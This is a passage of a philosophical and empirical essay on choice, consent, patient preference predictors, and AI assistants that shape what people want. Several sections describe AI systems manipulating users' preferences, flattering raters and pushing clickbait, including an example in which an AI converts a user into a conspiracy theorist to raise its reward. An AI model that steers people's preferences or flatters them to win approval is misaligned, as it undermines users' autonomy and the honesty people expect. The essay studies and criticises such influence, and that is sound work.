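Bernheim and colleagues object to ignoring choices and instead asking people how happy they are in each situation, because the answer depends on the word in the question. Suppose Norman scores 3 for how well fed he feels and 6 for how rested. Asked how "happy" he is, he gives being fed twice as much weight as being rested and says 4. Asked how "satisfied" he is, he reverses the weights and says 5. We can't learn from either answer how much the two feelings matter to him.

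Their solution uses reports of feelings and choices together:

1. Ask people what they would feel after each option in a choice.
2. Use their choices to estimate how much weight they give each feeling.
3. Ask what they feel when someone else picks the option, and apply the same weights.

Suppose Norma rates her guilt and her satisfaction with the money from 1 to 5, and her choices suggest that a point of guilt matters twice as much as a point of satisfaction.

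| Situation | Satisfaction with the money | Guilt | Satisfaction minus twice the guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| She splits the money | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| She keeps everything | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The weights explain why she splits the money, and they imply that she would be better off if someone gave her all of it.

### When a computer divided the money

Bernheim and colleagues tried this in an online experiment with 2,740 people, basing their main results on 2,365 of them. In seven games, participants chose between a more equal division, such as $2 each, and a less equal one, such as $4 for themselves and nothing for their partner. The share who chose the more equal division ranged from 32% to 83%, depending on the amounts. In another part, a computer picked the same divisions for them. After each decision, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial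 satisfaction, happiness, overall satisfaction, and sense of fairness and unfairness.

To express the results in dollars, the researchers compared each outcome with having the computer give the participant some money and the partner nothing. By this measure, getting $4 from the computer was worth $4. Taking the $4 themselves, when they could have chosen $2 each, was worth only $2.31 on average. (This average includes people who chose to share and only imagined taking the money.)

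Participants were better off with both kinds of division when the computer chose.

| How much more a division was worth when the computer chose it | More equal | Less equal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the alternative | $0.37 | $1.03 |
| Participants saw the alternative | $0.17 | $0.76 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 17 cents. People felt prouder of the more equal division when they had chosen it themselves, yet surprisingly they were not better off for choosing it. The second row suggests a reason. Someone who chooses $2 each knows that she turned down $4, while someone who gets $2 from a computer has nothing to compare it with. Much of the apparent benefit of not choosing the more equal division may therefore come from not knowing about the alternative, whereas most of the benefit for the less equal division remains when people know what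 they could have had.

People's own choices overstated how much they wanted equal divisions, because having the computer choose helped most when the division was unequal. The advantage of the more equal division over the less equal one was 80 cents larger when participants chose than when the computer did. Relying on how people felt about their own choices would therefore overestimate the share who were better off with the computer picking the more equal division, by 7% to just over 15%, depending on the game.

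Some participants could take a payment to leave a game without their partner knowing about the game. In the game with $2 each or $4 for the participant, playing was worth $4.11 to them based on their decisions about leaving, but $5.01 based on their feelings when the researchers assigned them to play. A second game had a gap of about the same size, and a third had no significant gap. The option to leave seems to have made playing less pleasant, and people who left felt worse than if the computer had given them the same money. This is direct evidence that people have feelings about deciding whether to face a choice.

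### How far the results go

The researchers calculated the $1.03 figure from ratings, and nobody actually paid that amount to have a computer choose. Their calculation assumes that feelings matter just as much to people when someone else makes the choice. They found that weights estimated from decisions with an exit option accurately predicted decisions without one, but participants made the choice in both cases. When the computer chose, participants made no choice that could be used to check the weights, so the assumption is hard to test for the same reason that Norma's wishes are hard to discover. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that some assumption of this kind is always necessary.

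The comparison also changed what participants' partners would learn. When participants chose, their partners would learn what the participants had done and could have done instead, but when the computer chose, the partners would learn that the participant was not responsible. Some of the $1.03 may therefore reflect relief at not looking selfish, which people might feel less if they chose in private.

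The method also assumes that people's basic desires are about their own feelings. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial, since it means that nothing can make a person worse off if she never becomes aware of it. By this measure, a fake "accept" button would not make Ana worse off as long as she felt just as proud after pressing it. If the constitutive view is right, the method would also leave out any reason she failed to create by not committing herself.

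The sharing-game results don't show that people are generally better off when computers choose for them, because sharing games are unusually good at producing guilt and the stakes were a few dollars. In a later survey, Bernheim and colleagues asked 482 people about raising the penalty for withdrawing their retirement savings early from 10% to 30%. While 44% said the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, only 19% said so if the government imposed it. People also expected to feel much more anger and irritation if the penalty was imposed. Some of the difference may reflect distrust of government rather than a wish to choose, but the survey shows that being the one who chooses can also make an outcome seem better.

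In many everyday cases, it makes little difference who chooses. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can usually assume that people care only about what they get, and can learn a great deal from choices by making that assumption. If Ana always buys the same brand of rice, an AI can safely buy it for her.

### What an AI learns from Norma's choices

An AI trained on Norma's choices would learn to split the money and would predict her choices perfectly. If it then divided money on her behalf, it would always split the money, and she would never get what she wanted. More records of her choices would not help, because she made all of them herself.

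Sometimes the AI could just ask people what they want it to choose. Suppose Ana has to pick a pension plan at the hospital. A carefully designed plan is worth 100 points to her, but working it out would cause her 30 points' worth of stress. A simple plan is worth 80 and would cause her 5. She would pick the simple plan, which leaves her with 75 points rather than 70. An AI that copied her would pick it too, although it could have worked out the better plan without causing her any stress. Such cases may be common. In another of the surveys, nearly half of the people who thought more planning would improve their finances, health or careers gave stress, complexity or feeling overwhelmed as a reason for not doing more. But Ana could easily tell the AI which plan she would want if it did the work.

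The AI can't solve this by asking Norma. If it offers to keep all the money for her, she becomes responsible for the answer and says no. It could keep the money without asking, but this might not make her happy either. The computer in the experiment was not acting for the participants, and their partners knew it. An AI that Norma bought, trained and could overrule is more like an employee, and she might feel guilty about what it did for her. The AI also has reason to care that her friend would lose half the money, whether or not Norma felt guilty.

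Ana's choice could have a little of Norma's problem. Suppose she would choose medicine partly because she would feel guilty about abandoning patients. If an AI declined the hospital's offer for her, she might be relieved to become a philosopher without having to disappoint anyone herself, or she might be furious. To find out which is more likely, the AI would need to know how she has felt when other people made important decisions for her, which a record of her own choices would not include.

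## Can a predicted decision carry the authority of a real one?

An AI that knew how Ana had felt about earlier decisions might correctly predict that she would be pleased if it accepted the hospital's job offer for her. It might still have no right to accept, because accepting gives the hospital a claim on Ana's time and gives her a duty to turn up, and normally only she can create either one.

### Acts that change what people may do

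If Ana tells a colleague that he may borrow her bicycle, he can ride it home without stealing it. Philosophers call her ability to change what he may do a normative power. People use such powers when they promise, consent or vote. A promise gives the person who makes it a duty, consent permits an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting, and votes settle who may govern.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of these powers. As *Promises, reasons, and normative powers* (2010) explains, Raz thought that someone promises by communicating an intention to take on an obligation through that very act. Consent requires less, as an example of Raz's in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* illustrates. A woman enters a park after reading that all visitors must obey certain rules. She only wants to enjoy the park, but she consents to the rules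 by entering, since she knows this will bind her.

Raz also held that such acts change people's duties "normatively" and not "causally". Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, offers one way to understand this, in which saying "I promise" partly constitutes the obligation rather than causing it, much as an umpire's call makes a pitch a strike.

Correctly predicting that Ana will consent does not change what anyone is permitted to do, because she has not yet consented. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, notes that a power has its normal effect only when someone exercises it. He compares hypothetical consent, which a person would give in certain conditions but has not given, to water that a thirsty person would have had if things had been different.

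Enoch also mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. You want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would gladly say yes if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. A perfect preference model would predict both reactions, but its prediction would not give you his permission.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can consent silently. Manson argues that nobody can consent in the mind alone, while Chang thinks that people can exercise normative powers, including the power to forgive, without communicating. If consent is a mental act, an AI that read Ana's thoughts and found her silently agreeing would have detected real consent. On both views, though, she does not consent on Monday to something she will only agree to on Friday.

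### Having the last say and living by one's own values

People sometimes rely on hypothetical consent. When an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive, doctors give her one, and a natural justification is that she would have agreed.

A sceptic can say that the patient's hypothetical consent does not help justify the transfusion. She would have agreed because she wants to live, and that wish seems to justify it by itself. Enoch replies with a patient who would refuse blood because she is a committed Christian Scientist. A doctor can respect her refusal without believing her religion's teachings, and would have the same reason to respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal. In both cases, the refusal matters because it would come from the patient's own deepest commitments, whatever they are.

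Enoch contrasts her with a patient who would refuse because he is terrified of needles. He may want to avoid the transfusion just as strongly as she does, but he regards his fear as something to overcome.

| Patient | Awake and refusing | Unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Terrified of needles | A transfusion overrides his decision | A transfusion raises no serious problem |
| Committed Christian Scientist | A transfusion overrides her decision and violates her deepest values | A transfusion still violates her deepest values |

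Two concerns about autonomy explain the pattern. One is that people should be able to live by values they identify with, which Enoch calls non-alienation. The other is sovereignty, or having the last say over certain matters. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. None of his deepest values is at stake, but it is his dinner and his body, so if he insists, she should pass it.

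Hypothetical consent can help with the first concern, because treating an unconscious person as she would have wanted respects her values, but it cannot satisfy the second, because she has made no decision to respect. Enoch's clearest case is sex, which is impermissible if someone has said no, whatever they would have said in other conditions.

A preference model could therefore help other people respect Ana's values, but its forecasts would not have the authority of her own decision. Even if the evidential view is right about all her preferences and the AI predicted them perfectly, it would still need her permission.

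Enoch's most difficult case is an unconscious Christian Scientist who, if awake, would have lost his nerve and asked for blood. A model of his choices would recommend the transfusion, while a model of his deepest values would recommend against it. Enoch is not sure which to follow. Anyone who builds a model to stand in for patients has to decide whether it should predict their choices or their deepest values.

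### How well relatives know what patients want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

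In many countries, doctors ask relatives to use substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided if she were able to, and a moral claim that the right choice is the one she would have made.

Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses and their representatives, mostly relatives, tried to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-representative pairs, the representatives were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed her wishes with them. A later review, *Advance Care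 Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median agreement of 71%.

Even these figures can overstate how much relatives know. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a study of 200 pairs of patients and relatives, relatives correctly predicted 96% of the time whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

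### Predicting the patient's answer with a model

If relatives are often wrong, a computer might do better. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule based on American opinion polls. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule uses only the patient's prognosis, but its predictions were as accurate as those of people who knew her.

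*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) examines whether a more refined "patient preference predictor" is feasible. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, then use the answers to predict what a similar patient would want. Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, social media posts and medical records. While she was well, the patient could also answer questions for the model or play a game that made her trade one value against another.

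Researchers have begun to test simpler ideas related to this one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models that used survey data to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, 28 of a patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict 20 more.

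| Predictor | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other representatives, 2006 review | 2,595 pairs | 68% |
| Simple rule, 2007 | Mostly easier scenarios from the same studies | 78.5%, against 78.4% for representatives |
| Machine-learning models, 2025 | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4 | 50 synthetic patients | About 70% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the questions differed in difficulty. The Swiss result is the most useful because the models also outperformed people's own partners on the same question. The GPT-4 study is weaker evidence about real people because its "patients" were computer-generated, although the researchers based them on the choices of people who had had cancer. GPT-4 needed more than five sample choices from each patient to do much better than a coin toss, scoring 53% after five and 64% after ten.

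NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size. The system is also meant to help people work out their priorities, so participants may have agreed with it partly because it influenced them.

Nobody can check a prediction about S by asking her. If she dies, it can never be checked, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants, so her answer may not show what she wanted before. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined cases, and on people interviewed shortly before losing the ability to decide. As of April 2026, the team had not finished building and testing its own detailed prototype.

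There may also be no existing preference to check the prediction against. If S never thought about feeding tubes, a predictor can at best forecast the preference she would have formed if asked.

### Objections to predicting for a patient

Some critics say that a prediction based on a patient's age or education uses the wrong kind of reason. Suppose most unmarried graduates in their thirties would refuse a certain treatment. A patient in that group who refuses it does not do so because she is an unmarried graduate, and she could have decided differently. Critics compare relying on such a prediction to holding a bus company liable for an accident just because a blue bus was involved and the company owns 99% of the town's blue buses.

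Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that a predictor can use a patient's background as a clue without treating it as the cause of her choice. For example, people born in one region may be more likely to refuse aggressive treatment because they dislike burdening others, and that dislike is harder to measure than a birthplace. They add that a court starts by presuming that the company is not liable, whereas doctors treating someone like S often have no default treatment.

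A personalised predictor would answer part of the objection by drawing on what S herself wrote. But if the aim is to respect her values, a correct prediction based on her age does that as well as one based on her diary. The diary is more useful because it may reveal unusual wishes, and her family could judge whether the reasons in it sounded like hers.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, thinks Jardas and colleagues answer the earlier objections well, but raises a new one. S might have cared how other people worked out her wishes. She might have hated software reading her emails to decide whether she lived, even if it predicted her wishes correctly. Mainz does not claim this objection is enough to reject predictors altogether.

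Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could also predict whether a patient would want it used. If it predicted that S would have objected, doctors would have a reason to turn it off, but if it predicted that she would have approved, they would be using the model's own prediction to justify relying on it. It would be better to ask people while they can still answer. In the largest survey that Jardas and colleagues cite, nearly 80% of patients wanted doctors or relatives to use a predictor if it made relatives' predictions more accurate, and 15% did not want anyone to use it. Only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if their family objected.

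Another objection is that using a predictor sidelines the family. Some bioethicists think that relatives have a right to decide together how to care for one of their own, even if they are bad at predicting what the patient would want. That right must have limits. If a family refused short-term treatment for an unconscious 30-year-old who would recover fully with it, doctors would want good evidence that the patient would have refused it.

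In *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, 33.9% of patients who had not named a representative, and 21.8% of those who had, preferred to leave decisions to their doctors rather than their families. Many who preferred their families said they did so because their relatives knew their wishes, but the 2006 review undermines that belief.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of 26 people experienced in making decisions for patients supported using predictors, but a common theme was that they, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. Some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. Hospitals could meet much of the objection about families by giving relatives the prediction as advice, though that objection would still apply in full to a binding prediction.

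### When the patient can still answer

S cannot exercise her right to decide, so doctors who follow a good prediction do not bypass a decision she could have made. But suppose Ana is under sedation for a scan when her doctors discover that she needs an operation, and a perfect model predicts that she would agree to it. The surgeon can reasonably rely on the prediction if Ana will die within the hour without the operation, but should ask her if it can wait until she wakes up.

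For that hour, Ana is as unable to answer as S is, but the surgeon can get her answer in time. Enoch describes a similar case in which a man is about to cross a dangerous bridge and you cannot warn him because you do not share a language. You may hold him back until an interpreter arrives. Once he understands the danger, you can no longer justify holding him back by appealing to what he would decide if he understood it.

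A perfect model removes one reason to ask Ana, which is to find out what she will say. The other reason is that her saying yes is what makes the operation permissible. If the surgeon went ahead without asking, she could complain even if the operation succeeded and she would certainly have agreed. (Friends who have borrowed each other's umbrellas for years need not ask every time, but they have given each other real permission through what they have done.)

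The hospital that wants to hire Ana has until Friday to get her answer. No emergency justifies acting on a forecast instead.

### Votes that nobody cast

An AI proxy for voting would predict how a person would vote and cast the vote on her behalf. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults holds a referendum on building a swimming pool. Only 400 vote, and the pool wins by 220 to 180. A perfect model then predicts that the other 600 would have voted 350 to 250 against. With the predicted votes added, the pool would lose by 530 to 470.

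The second result is better evidence of what the residents want, and the council might sensibly hold another referendum because of it. But the pool has won under the town's rules. Some of the 600 may have stayed home because they were content to let others decide, and counting their predicted votes would take that choice away from them. Enoch argues that a dictatorship ruling in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, because its people would have no say.

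Some countries let voters appoint another person to vote for them. If the rules allowed it, a resident could appoint an AI in the same way. The AI's vote would count because she had appointed it, even if it had misjudged what she wanted.

### Authorising a model in advance

People could give a predictor a similar role before they fall ill. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive, a document about their future care, whether they want a representative or a predictor to decide for them. Earp and colleagues discuss another suggestion, that the model fill in the directive and the person correct and approve it while she still can.

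If Ana reads the model's answers and approves them, they become her decisions, just as a letter drafted by an assistant becomes hers when she signs it. If she only authorises the model to decide later, her only decision is to let it decide. If it then refuses a ventilator, her doctors can point to her authorisation, but she never decided against ventilators. Similarly, a lawyer with power of attorney can bind Ana to the sale of her house, although she did not choose the buyer.

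Ana's authorisation can therefore give authority to a prediction without making it her decision. That authority extends only as far as she granted it, so a model she authorised to refuse treatment has no authority to accept a job for her. It is doubtful whether her authorisation would cover a new version of the model that she had never heard of, or a model whose developer had misled her about its accuracy.

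Normative powers include the power to cancel an arrangement as well as to create one, and cancelling also requires the person to act. If the AI predicts on Monday that Ana will withdraw her authorisation on Wednesday, she has not yet withdrawn it, though the AI would have an excellent reason to check with her before doing anything irreversible. Once she withdraws it, the AI cannot carry on, even if it predicts that she will change her mind by Friday.

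Ana can withdraw her authorisation in practice only if she knows it is in force and hears about each important decision while she can still stop it. If the AI told her about the hospital job only after the acceptance was final, she could withdraw it for future decisions but not for that one. She should also not have to convince the model that she means it. Even after she withdraws, the hospital may still have a claim on her if it turned away other candidates because of an acceptance she had authorised.

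Patients who have lost the ability to decide cannot withdraw an authorisation in this way, and their wishes may have changed since they gave it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Asking people to renew their authorisation every few years would catch some of these changes, but not those that happen after a patient can no longer decide. A woman with advanced dementia might keep pulling out a feeding tube that the model predicts she would have wanted. Earp and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors should find out what such patients want now, as far as the patients can express it, because their current wishes may be a clue to their earlier ones and may also matter in their own right. Pulling out the tube may not count as withdrawing her authorisation, but her doctors would need a better reason to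 put it back than the model's prediction that she would once have agreed.

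## What should an AI assistant do if its help shapes preferences?

Ana's AI picks the articles she reads and tells her what it predicts she will do. If this help gradually changes what she wants, the AI's predictions may come true partly because it influenced her. A model that predicts what an unconscious patient wants doesn't have this problem, because it cannot change the patient's mind.

### Two ways to become more accurate

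In *Predicting and Preferring*, Sharadin points out that an inaccurate forecast can be corrected by changing either the forecast or the world. A weather model can't make it rain, so its developers have to improve its forecasts. But a system that recommends articles shows people more of what it predicts they will like, and people tend to like things more after seeing them often (the mere-exposure effect).

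Suppose an app predicts each week whether Ana would rather read about medicine or philosophy, and then shows her mostly articles on the topic it predicted. In the first week, she has a 52% chance of picking medicine. Each week of seeing mostly one topic reduces her chance of picking the other by a tenth. (I.e. 48% falls to 43.2%. Real exposure effects may be much smaller.)

| Week | Accuracy if the app predicts medicine | Accuracy if the app predicts philosophy |
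|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 57% | 53% |
| 5 | 69% | 66% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% |
| 20 | 94% | 93% |

The app that predicts philosophy starts out wrong about Ana and ends up almost as accurate as the other, though neither has learned anything about her. An app could also improve by learning that she reads about medicine on weekdays and philosophy on Sundays, and an accuracy score rewards both kinds of improvement.

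Sharadin imagines a doctor whose software predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The patient says he prefers surgery, so the doctor tries to protect the software's accuracy score by offering to show him gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps. Hospitals can prevent this by not rewarding doctors for the software's accuracy. It is much harder to show that training does not reward a model for influencing patients in a similar way. Sharadin knows of no method that would show this, and argues that researchers should not test preference predictors on patients until they have one.

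Developers could remove part of the incentive by scoring only forecasts that Ana never saw and that did not affect what she read. But many systems are trained to get clicks or approval, and changing what people want can also help them get those.

### Whose preferences should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI whose actions can change a person's reward function. Its designers have to decide which of the person's reward functions to use to score each action.

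In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. The ordinary Bob scores a day of conspiracy theories at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at 100. Suppose the ordinary Bob scores a day without them at 0. Here are the totals for three days, starting with the ordinary Bob.

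| Whose preferences count | Three days of conspiracy theories | Three days of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the time of each action | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

An AI that counts Bob's current or final preferences will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Counting his initial preferences prevents this, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one and convert him again whenever he lost interest. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that counted a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

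Counting initial preferences does not always prevent influence either. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems follow rules much like these. Recommenders trained on clicks are roughly optimized for the preferences people have at the time of each click. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers are roughly optimized for the preferences people have after reading the answer, so training can reward flattery that wins the rater over.

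Designers could keep the AI from converting Bob by making it plan only a day or two ahead, since converting him brings no benefit until the third day. But such a system will use more clickbait, which brings a benefit immediately and loses users' trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, which allows the AI to act only if the person would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing, whichever preferences they could come to have. Ana's AI could point out a mistake in her contract, because she would be glad of that whether she became a physician or a philosopher. It could not steer her towards medicine if the philosopher she might become would object. In Bob's case, the rule forbids the AI from doing anything.

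"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for an AI that can change people's preferences, and finds that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. It assumes that the AI already knows every preference a person could have and how its actions would change them, so better predictions would not solve the problem. The mathematics also cannot distinguish good influence from bad. The same numbers could describe an AI that influenced someone harmfully or one that played him symphonies, which he found tedious at first and then loved.

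### How much AI changes what people think and choose

AI can change people's opinions while they write about them. In the two experiments of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an AI that suggested text favouring one side. Those who used it moved towards that side in a later survey. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias did not prevent the change, and that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. One explanation is that people had in effect written the biased views themselves, much as Johansson and colleagues' participants gave reasons for choices they had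 not made.

AI also affects financial choices. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, then showed them either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. Afterwards, 81% revised their choices. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations, so people moved towards the advice but gave more weight to their own first choices.

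The study closest to Ana's situation is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they later followed its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

People do not always follow AI, however. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people on how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person did not change how much people gave.

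Influence can also be helpful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for whatever a person was already inclined to do than against it. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them apart. People also became more accurate on questions with a right answer. They seem to have learned something from the chatbot despite its flattery.

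Using AI seems to change how much people prefer it to humans. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, among participants who talked to an AI for 28 days, the share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to have personal conversations, but fell slightly among those assigned to other topics. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) reports that people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system trained on their choices would wrongly predict that their enjoyment was increasing.

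These studies leave little doubt that AI can influence people. But most measured opinions or single decisions, so they are weaker evidence that AI could change a lasting preference such as Ana's choice of career.

### Holding the AI to the standards of its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should design an AI to meet standards that suit its role, as we expect of a teacher or an accountant, and stop treating a person's preferences as its target. A good assistant would learn Ana's preferences to help her, but would not assume that her taste in one situation carries over to another. It would let her values grow without manipulating them and refuse to harm other people for her.

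They argue that developers already do some of this without describing it that way. People who rate a chatbot's answers during training often judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless, rather than whether they like it. Developers could ask similar questions about what makes a good assistant.

Such an assistant would compare the contracts for Ana, admit that it could not say which job was better, and leave the choice to her, much as Chang recommends. It would not keep sending her articles about medicine just because it expected her to choose medicine.

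The proposal explains why it would be wrong for the AI to manipulate Ana even if she ended up pleased. But "don't manipulate her" is useful only if the AI's designers can tell manipulation from help, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to do so. They want the people affected to agree on the standards. Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that this burdens those people and could favour communities that are already well organised.

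### Limiting how far the AI moves her

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence preferences and propose five limits on how it does so. Over time, the AI should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, lead her somewhere she will regret, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should also not move her preferences too far from what they would otherwise have been.

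They express this last limit mathematically. Suppose that on any day, Ana's chance of choosing medicine may differ by at most 8 percentage points from what it would have been without her AI, and that these daily differences may add up to at most 20 points.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of medicine without the AI | 50% | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Chance of medicine with the AI | 52% | 55% | 58% | 62% |
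| Gap in percentage points | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The AI breaks the first limit on Thursday, and it also breaks the second because the gaps add up to 24. Nobody can observe what Ana would have wanted without the AI, so developers would have to estimate it, perhaps from similar people who did not use an AI.

The five limits work better together than separately. Converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist would pass the test of regret, because he ends up glad to be one, but fail the test of accurate beliefs. For Ana, the AI would correct any mistakes about the jobs and might ask the university to keep its offer open longer.

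But the size of a change does not show whether it is good. An honest conversation with a nurse might move Ana by 30 points, while a dishonest advertisement moves her by 3. Kanwal and Tran leave others to set the limits and the point of comparison, though they suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They also grant that someone with an addiction may need more influence.

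### Questions and reversible defaults

Designers could instead have the AI ask questions that help people reflect. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested this and other designs with 3,793 British and American adults in scenarios built around four well-known biases. AI could reduce the biases, but the effect varied by design and by bias. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's choices did not move closer together when the chatbot asked more questions, so the questions were probably not what made their chatbot useful.

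Ana's AI might ask what she would miss most about each job. This could help her think, but such questions could also help construct her preference, as they did for Slovic's participants. If the AI asked about patients first, it might tilt her towards medicine without recommending anything. It could reduce this risk by asking her to write down her own view first, as the people in the pension experiment did. She could then see how far her view had moved and ask herself why.

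The AI could also act by default but make its actions easy to reverse. It could order Ana's groceries with free returns, or draft her acceptance and leave it unsent. This limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but it does not reverse a change in what she wants. After 20 weeks of medical articles, Ana could switch off the feed with one tap and still prefer medicine, or she might see no reason to switch it off.

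### Why following preferences is often good enough

Supporters of preference-based design can reply that no assistant is neutral. Even telling someone what she prefers makes her a little more likely to prefer it, as Sharadin accepts, and an AI that says nothing leaves advertisers and friends to influence her. Sharadin therefore objects only to changing people's preferences to make forecasts more accurate, not to every side effect of a forecast.

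Asking also takes time. If an AI asked Ana about 40 small decisions a day and she spent 30 seconds on each, she would lose 20 minutes, mostly on things she did not care about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that matching preferences is reasonable for tasks such as buying groceries and planning travel, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality. Kanwal and Tran also think systems with little influence need fewer safeguards.

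This is a good defence of letting an AI buy rice, but a weaker one of recommenders, because each article is a trivial choice, but the combined effect of thousands may not be trivial. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) also challenges the usual justification for recommenders, that they estimate what users prefer and so recommend things that are good for them. An AI can probably skip the questions when a choice is minor and unlikely to affect what Ana wants later.

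### Is there a test for legitimate influence?

Users' approval is not a reliable test of whether an AI assistant is shaping their preferences well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For values, the scale runs from helping a user clarify what she cares about to her systematically handing her moral judgements over to the AI. The most severe cases of each kind of distortion occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind. In a separate set of conversations with user ratings, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with at least a moderate risk.

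The scale is useful as a warning because developers can apply it without knowing a user's true values. For the same reason, it measures only the potential for harm, and some people may have good reasons to let an AI decide. It would also miss the influence of Ana's article feed, since she never asks the feed to judge anything for her.

A more promising test is whether the person was convinced by reasons or merely deferred to the AI, a distinction Landes, Francis and Everett draw in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. People seem somewhat sensitive to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a finding by Landes and colleagues that few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. If the AI truthfully tells Ana that junior doctors at this hospital spend half their time on paperwork, she can check the claim and decide how much it matters, whereas mere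 exposure gives her nothing to check. Telling people about an influence is not enough to make it legitimate, though, as the warnings about biased suggestions showed.

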